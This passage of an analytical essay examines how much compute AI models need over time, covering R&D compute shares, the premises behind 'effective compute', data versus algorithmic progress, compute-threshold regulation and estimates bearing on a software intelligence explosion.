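| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 | 4.6 |

The last column matters because the accounts are in dollars. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to leave chips idle more than final runs do, with more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore probably pays for fewer operations. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the difference in utilisation is, and the factor of two here is only an illustration.

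The OpenAI estimate depends on several assumptions. Reports based on investor documents put the company's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter being one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion. If the period was three years, total spending would be $6 billion and the share for final runs about 8%. The cost of the final runs is also uncertain, and GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that cost. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million, while the lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion.

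A video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost of MiniMax's final runs. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's research spending that went to final runs falls to about 12%, but this is a lower bound because the spending total still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai's spending figure covers only compute from outside suppliers, so its true share for final runs may be lower than 12.3%.

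These ratios are also too broad to measure the compute used to develop any one model. R&D compute includes basic research, synthetic data and models that the companies never released, and some of the experiments will benefit later models. Denain and Wu allow for a delay of about three months between spending and release, but no fixed delay can match each experiment to the models it contributed to.

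The well-known $5.576 million cost of DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the same kinds of work. Its developers calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. They stated that it covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's R&D compute spending as at the three companies in the table, the total would be about $25 million to $58 million. This range illustrates how much the omission could matter and is not an estimate of what DeepSeek actually spent.

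Spending that a company reports as "training" can also include experiments. Epoch AI cites a press report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Dividing the $4.1 billion by the number of models released would probably greatly overstate the cost of each final run.

### When the omission changes the halving time

Let F be the compute for the final run, E the development compute, and k = (F + E) / F the ratio of total to final compute. If R is the efficiency factor for final runs, the factor for total compute is

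R_total = R × k_old / k_new.

If k is the same for both models, it cancels out. With k at 10 throughout, every model needs ten times as much compute as the series shows, but the total halves just as quickly. On a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, the line moves up and keeps its slope. Leaving out development compute changes the slope only if k drifts over time:

annual factor for total compute = annual factor for final runs / annual growth factor of k.

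Suppose the compute for final runs falls threefold a year, while k, the ratio of total compute to final-run compute, rises from 5 to 10 over two years. Because k grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, total compute falls only 2.1-fold a year. It halves every 11 months, compared with every 7.6 months for final-run compute. If k instead falls from 10 to 5 over two years, total compute falls 4.2-fold a year and halves every 5.8 months.

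The same drift matters less over a longer period. For the ImageNet series, if k doubled over seven years, the halving time would lengthen from 15.4 to 18.8 months. A tenfold rise would lengthen it to 39 months, and a tenfold fall would shorten it to 9.6 months. k would have to rise 44-fold to keep total compute from falling.

There is reason to expect k to rise at leading companies. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive with AI has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. More experiments would raise k unless the compute used for final runs grew just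 as fast.

Recent figures from Anthropic are consistent with a rise. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). With Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips and prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $120 million to $560 million, or 1% to 6% of that quarter's spending. This doesn't give a value for k, because the spending also covers running models for customers. That use took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a larger share than in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

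For a fixed target, k can also fall over time, because a leading company often reaches a score first and others later match it with less compute. The later companies can learn from published methods and skip many failed experiments. Denain and Wu consider MiniMax's larger share of spending on final runs, compared with OpenAI's, consistent with this, though Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. If the first model to reach the score had OpenAI's dollar ratio of 10.4 and a later one had MiniMax's 4.4, a tenfold fall in the cost of the final run would mean a 24-fold fall in total cost. If the later model had Z.ai's ratio instead, total cost would fall only 13-fold.

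## What a falling compute requirement does and does not show

Each result so far shows that a given score now takes R times less training compute than it did. Many people conclude from this that better methods have multiplied everyone's compute by R. On this view, a developer who has 10^25 FLOP and methods ten times as efficient as those of a reference year has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, and can build whatever it could have built with 10^26 FLOP and the old methods.

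The first statement concerns one score, which some model has already reached. The second concerns every score, including ones that nobody has reached yet. Getting from the first to the second takes four premises:

1. The score measures the same ability at both dates.
2. Only the methods changed.
3. Developers could have scaled up the old method until it matched the new one.
4. The factor is the same at other amounts of compute and on other tasks.

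### Testing the premises

Two models can reach the same fixed score and still differ in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A study that used a fixed pretraining loss as its target would have missed this gain.

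A benchmark can also overstate general progress if developers target the skill it tests. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. Progress shared by all developers raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but 11-fold on the mathematics test MATH Level 5. After they allowed for date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as efficient on MATH Level 5. They suspect that some developers targeted mathematics.

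Those developers do seem to have made their models better at mathematics, and such training often seems to help with other tasks too. But this supports a narrower conclusion, because an 11-fold reduction in the compute needed to reach a mathematics score may come from something that helps mostly with mathematics, while 11 times more compute would have improved nearly everything the old models did.

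The second premise fails when a model learns from a stronger one whose compute nobody counts. It can also fail through double counting, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) explains. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of peak speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5 times as efficient. But an outsider who estimates the company's compute by assuming its chips run at the usual 60% has already counted that gain, so multiplying by 1.5 would count it twice.

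Byrnes suspects that this inflates a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that methods improve about fourfold a year. Efficiency factors based on FLOP counts avoid the problem, as long as nobody adds engineering savings to them.

The third premise concerns how 2012 models would have performed with more compute, which nobody has observed. Hernandez and Brown first considered what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute. They instead imagined 2012 models with more compute, more parameters, enough extra data to prevent overfitting and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

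Even this favors the old methods, because the extra data may not have existed in usable form. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment with old and new training methods, puts OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of web pages like those GPT-2 was trained on, at about 9 billion tokens. A run of 10^23 FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, needs about 580 billion tokens, so the old methods would have had to go through OpenWebText about 64 times.

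Training larger networks also used to fail or run out of memory. According to the same experiment's discussion, research on model design may have contributed most by making large amounts of compute usable at all. If so, a measured efficiency factor understates what the new methods achieved. It also doesn't describe a multiplication of compute, because the old method couldn't have used the extra compute.

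As for the fourth premise, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from better chips, although the estimated reductions at large scales run into the thousands. Hernandez and Brown have few measurements, but they think compute requirements will fall at similar rates for other tasks that attract heavy investment and show clear progress, because ideas such as residual connections and normalisation aren't specific to images. They accept that the same ideas might help little with some reasoning tasks.

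One cannot multiply reductions in compute from different tasks. If the compute needed for a mathematics score falls tenfold one year and the compute needed for a programming score falls tenfold the next, neither requirement has necessarily fallen a hundredfold.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what a model can already do. Frontier progress is the improvement in what the largest training runs can achieve with a given amount of compute. If better methods saved the same share of compute at every scale and for every developer, the two would proceed at the same rate.

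There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster than progress at the frontier. A developer who is catching up knows the goal is reachable, can copy published methods and can train on a stronger model's answers. Experiments on small models also take less compute. But the frontier benefits most from methods that save more compute at larger scales, and leading companies keep some of their best methods and data to themselves. Few developers try hard to reach old scores with little compute, so catch-up series can miss savings that were already possible.

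Mertens and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They modelled each score as depending on training compute, date and developer. Separately, they tracked the least compute needed to reach a low MMLU-Pro score, set at 15% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The annual factors below are rough conversions of their totals.

| Quantity | Total factor | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency gain shared by all developers | 7.5 | 3.5 |
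| Fall in least compute for the low score, ten major developers | 50 | 6 |
| The same, including small developers | About 8,000 | 60 |

The least compute needed to reach a fixed score fell much faster than average efficiency improved, and including small developers made a very large difference. Some of this comes from selecting lucky or unusual models, a bias that grows with the number of models compared. Training on other models' output probably contributed too. Microsoft, whose phi models learned largely from synthetic text, was estimated to be 60.5 times as efficient as small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek.

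For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. This estimate probably understates the role of methods. They assume that compute has the same effect at every date, so if a new method works better at large scales, they count the extra benefit as an effect of compute.

Their frontier also starts with Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 came out earlier in the same period and was more capable. They report that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4.5's chips and training time imply growth of only a few hundred-fold, and the increase would be smaller still if measured from GPT-4.

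More recent evidence from frontier models has a similar problem. OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the data, in which the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

This doesn't mean that methods improved seven times as fast. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research at once and quickly increased its compute. That explanation is unconfirmed but would fit the same data. Separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute would require knowing the compute used for each model and the scaling curve of the older methods, and the published losses provide neither.

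### The estimate of 7.5 million

The best-known claim about effective compute comes from Hernandez and Brown. OpenAI had found that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. By 2018, ShuffleNet v2 could match AlexNet with 25 times less compute. They multiplied the two:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million.

They call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest and restrict the claim to systems near the 2018 peak in size, such as AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota 2 player.

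The first two premises are fairly safe here, since the networks shared the same training data and test. The estimate depends much more on the other two. A run 300,000 times the size of AlexNet's takes about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, whereas ShuffleNet v2 reached its target with about 2 × 10^16. For the estimate to be right, the factor of 25 must therefore hold for runs more than six million times as large, and for games and language as well as photographs.

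The third premise is even harder to interpret. Taken literally, the estimate implies that 2012 methods would have needed about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to match the leading systems of 2018, but it isn't clear which 2012 system one would scale up to play Go at AlphaZero's level.

Hernandez and Brown think a factor of 25 is probably too low, because they measured faster progress in translation and games and because the factor leaves out the savings behind each new ability, perhaps 100-fold or more. They also note, however, that some progress is specific to image recognition and may not carry over to other tasks.

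The total depends heavily on the factor chosen. The 61-fold saving in translation would give 18 million, and the eightfold saving in Go would give 2.4 million. An extra factor of 100 for new abilities would raise the original estimate from 7.5 million to 750 million. However, about 18 of the 23 doublings in the original estimate come from growth in actual compute, so we can be fairly confident that effective compute grew by a very large factor even if we are unsure how much methods contributed.

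### Better algorithms or better data

The usual name for the fall in compute, "algorithmic progress", may be wrong for language models. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data had a much larger effect than most other changes. In Millidge's view, few recent changes to the algorithms themselves had a large effect, and the exceptions, reinforcement learning and an added stage of training between pretraining and post-training, also depend heavily on data.

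Ho finds this largely persuasive in Epoch AI's newsletter. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if the compute requirement fell tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to account for that.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested the idea directly by training models with different combinations of recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Training used up to 10^19 FLOP, and the models were scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two-thirds of the total saving.

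The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But their compute figures suggest considerable overlap. Independent savings would multiply to 44-fold, whereas the reported joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year comes to only 15-fold over six years.

The result may also depend on the small scale of the runs, because careful filtering helps small models most. Most of the collections were selected from the same web crawl, so this source of progress could run out unless developers find or generate new text.

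One co-author of Gundlach and colleagues' paper has warned against concluding from it that data contributed little to progress. Some readers have concluded this because the algorithmic changes identified in the paper account for all but about a factor of three of the progress that Ho and colleagues had estimated. But the experiments measured loss, and better data may improve a model's answers much more than its loss. The experiments also do not show that data accounts for the remaining factor of three. The co-author takes them to suggest that many specific changes produced many specific improvements, which are hard to add up in one unit.

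Byrnes proposes a breakdown into five parts:

- **The learning algorithm.** Apart from the transformer itself and the correction to model size in 2022, Byrnes guesses that improvements since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.
- **Long contexts.** New forms of attention let models handle much longer texts. Byrnes considers this important but can't put a number on it.
- **Optimisation for particular hardware.** This takes constant work but has a ceiling, since utilisation can't exceed 100%.
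- **Data.** This includes material from human experts and text from other models.
- **New kinds of training and use.** Human feedback, long reasoning and the use of tools can change what a model does, so Byrnes doesn't think a gain in efficiency describes them well.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, the project that times how quickly a model can match GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less.

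| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Reduces the FLOP needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | No |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | Yes |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5 | Mostly no |
| Better data | 8 | Yes |

The two factors that reduce the FLOP count multiply to 40, which over seven years is a halving every 16 months. The resemblance to the AlexNet result means little, because Byrnes chose the factors to show that such a breakdown could reach 600, and acknowledges having no experience training language models. Still, the example shows how a large reduction in compute can come with only modest changes to the learning algorithm.

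If the goal is only to measure how much compute a score requires, it doesn't matter whether data or algorithms reduced it. The cause matters more for forecasting, because anyone can use a published algorithm but a company can keep a data set private. Data that raise scores on one kind of task may also do little for another.

### Rules based on training compute

Some proposals for controlling dangerous AI would ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain that the size of a pretraining run sometimes serves as a proxy for risk, and they list algorithmic progress among the main difficulties in checking compliance. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability keeps falling, a fixed limit will eventually allow training runs that produce it.

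*The Closing Window* distinguishes two stages of this problem. At first, governments have to lower the threshold for monitoring data centres. Later, training the model may take so little compute that someone could do it on a cluster too small to monitor, or even on a single consumer chip.

The paper cites compute requirements falling 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the limit is 10^24 FLOP, as in one proposed treaty. The last column assumes a server with eight H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, which performs about 10^23 FLOP a year.

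| Yearly fall in compute | Time until a run within the limit is enough | Time until one server could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The appropriate rate depends on whether a model with the dangerous ability already exists. If one does, and others can train on its answers or copy its methods, a catch-up rate is appropriate. If the limit is meant to stop anyone from creating the first such model, no teacher with that ability exists yet, so catch-up rates that include distillation would make the limit look weaker than it is.

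Forethought gives another reason why a limit might last longer than these rates suggest. If most past savings came from methods that work best at large scales, a cap on training runs would also slow much of the progress that could undermine it, and governments would have less need to restrict research. However, the evidence for this mostly concerns pretraining loss, and companies can respond to a cap in other ways. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods.

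### Forecasts of faster research

Forecasts can have larger errors because they extend a rate to abilities that no model has yet. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Ho notes that this date may be more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress.

The current dispute is about a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster without more computing hardware. Many models of it depend on a number r, which Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes as

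r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and slows if r is below 1. Ho points out that some estimates of r assumed a threefold efficiency gain each year. Using Ho's guess of tenfold instead would roughly double r, since ln 10 / ln 3 is 2.1. But that guess draws partly on catch-up studies, which include efficiency gains from distillation that the company with the strongest model couldn't repeat.

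Growth in scale may instead make the estimate of r too high. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 when researchers discover it, but by a factor of 4 after training runs have grown a thousandfold. A researcher who measures the gain at the end would credit the discovery with all of it. During a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay nearly constant, so most of that gain would not occur.

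Davidson argues that the resulting error depends on how companies measure their progress. Suppose a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. A fairer test would use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. With the same research inputs, the smaller gain lowers the estimate of r by about a quarter, for example from 1.2 to 0.9.

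Davidson believes that companies probably make such comparisons every few months, which would make the distortion small. If new methods arrive and compute grows at steady rates, three months bring a quarter as many new methods as a year and a quarter as much compute growth on a logarithmic scale. The distortion in each comparison is therefore about one-sixteenth as large on that scale, and four comparisons a year add up to a quarter of the distortion in a yearly comparison. In Davidson's example, the two measures would differ by a factor of about 1.07 a year instead of 1.33, and an r of 1.2 would fall only to 1.1.

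Measuring frequently answers the objection that old discoveries keep looking better as compute grows, because each comparison starts from methods that already include them. But progress may also depend on scale in another way. Forethought suggests that some methods become noticeable, and therefore discoverable, only once experiments reach a certain size. Frequent measurements during a period of growing compute would still count those discoveries, even though researchers with constant compute might never have made them.

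*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses how progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. METR attributes this speedup mostly to AI. Davidson counts it as evidence against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without faster growth in compute. But Anthropic's training compute was still growing, so the case can't show what would happen if that growth stopped. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the figures needed to compare both measures of progress, including how well their new methods perform at the previous year's scale.
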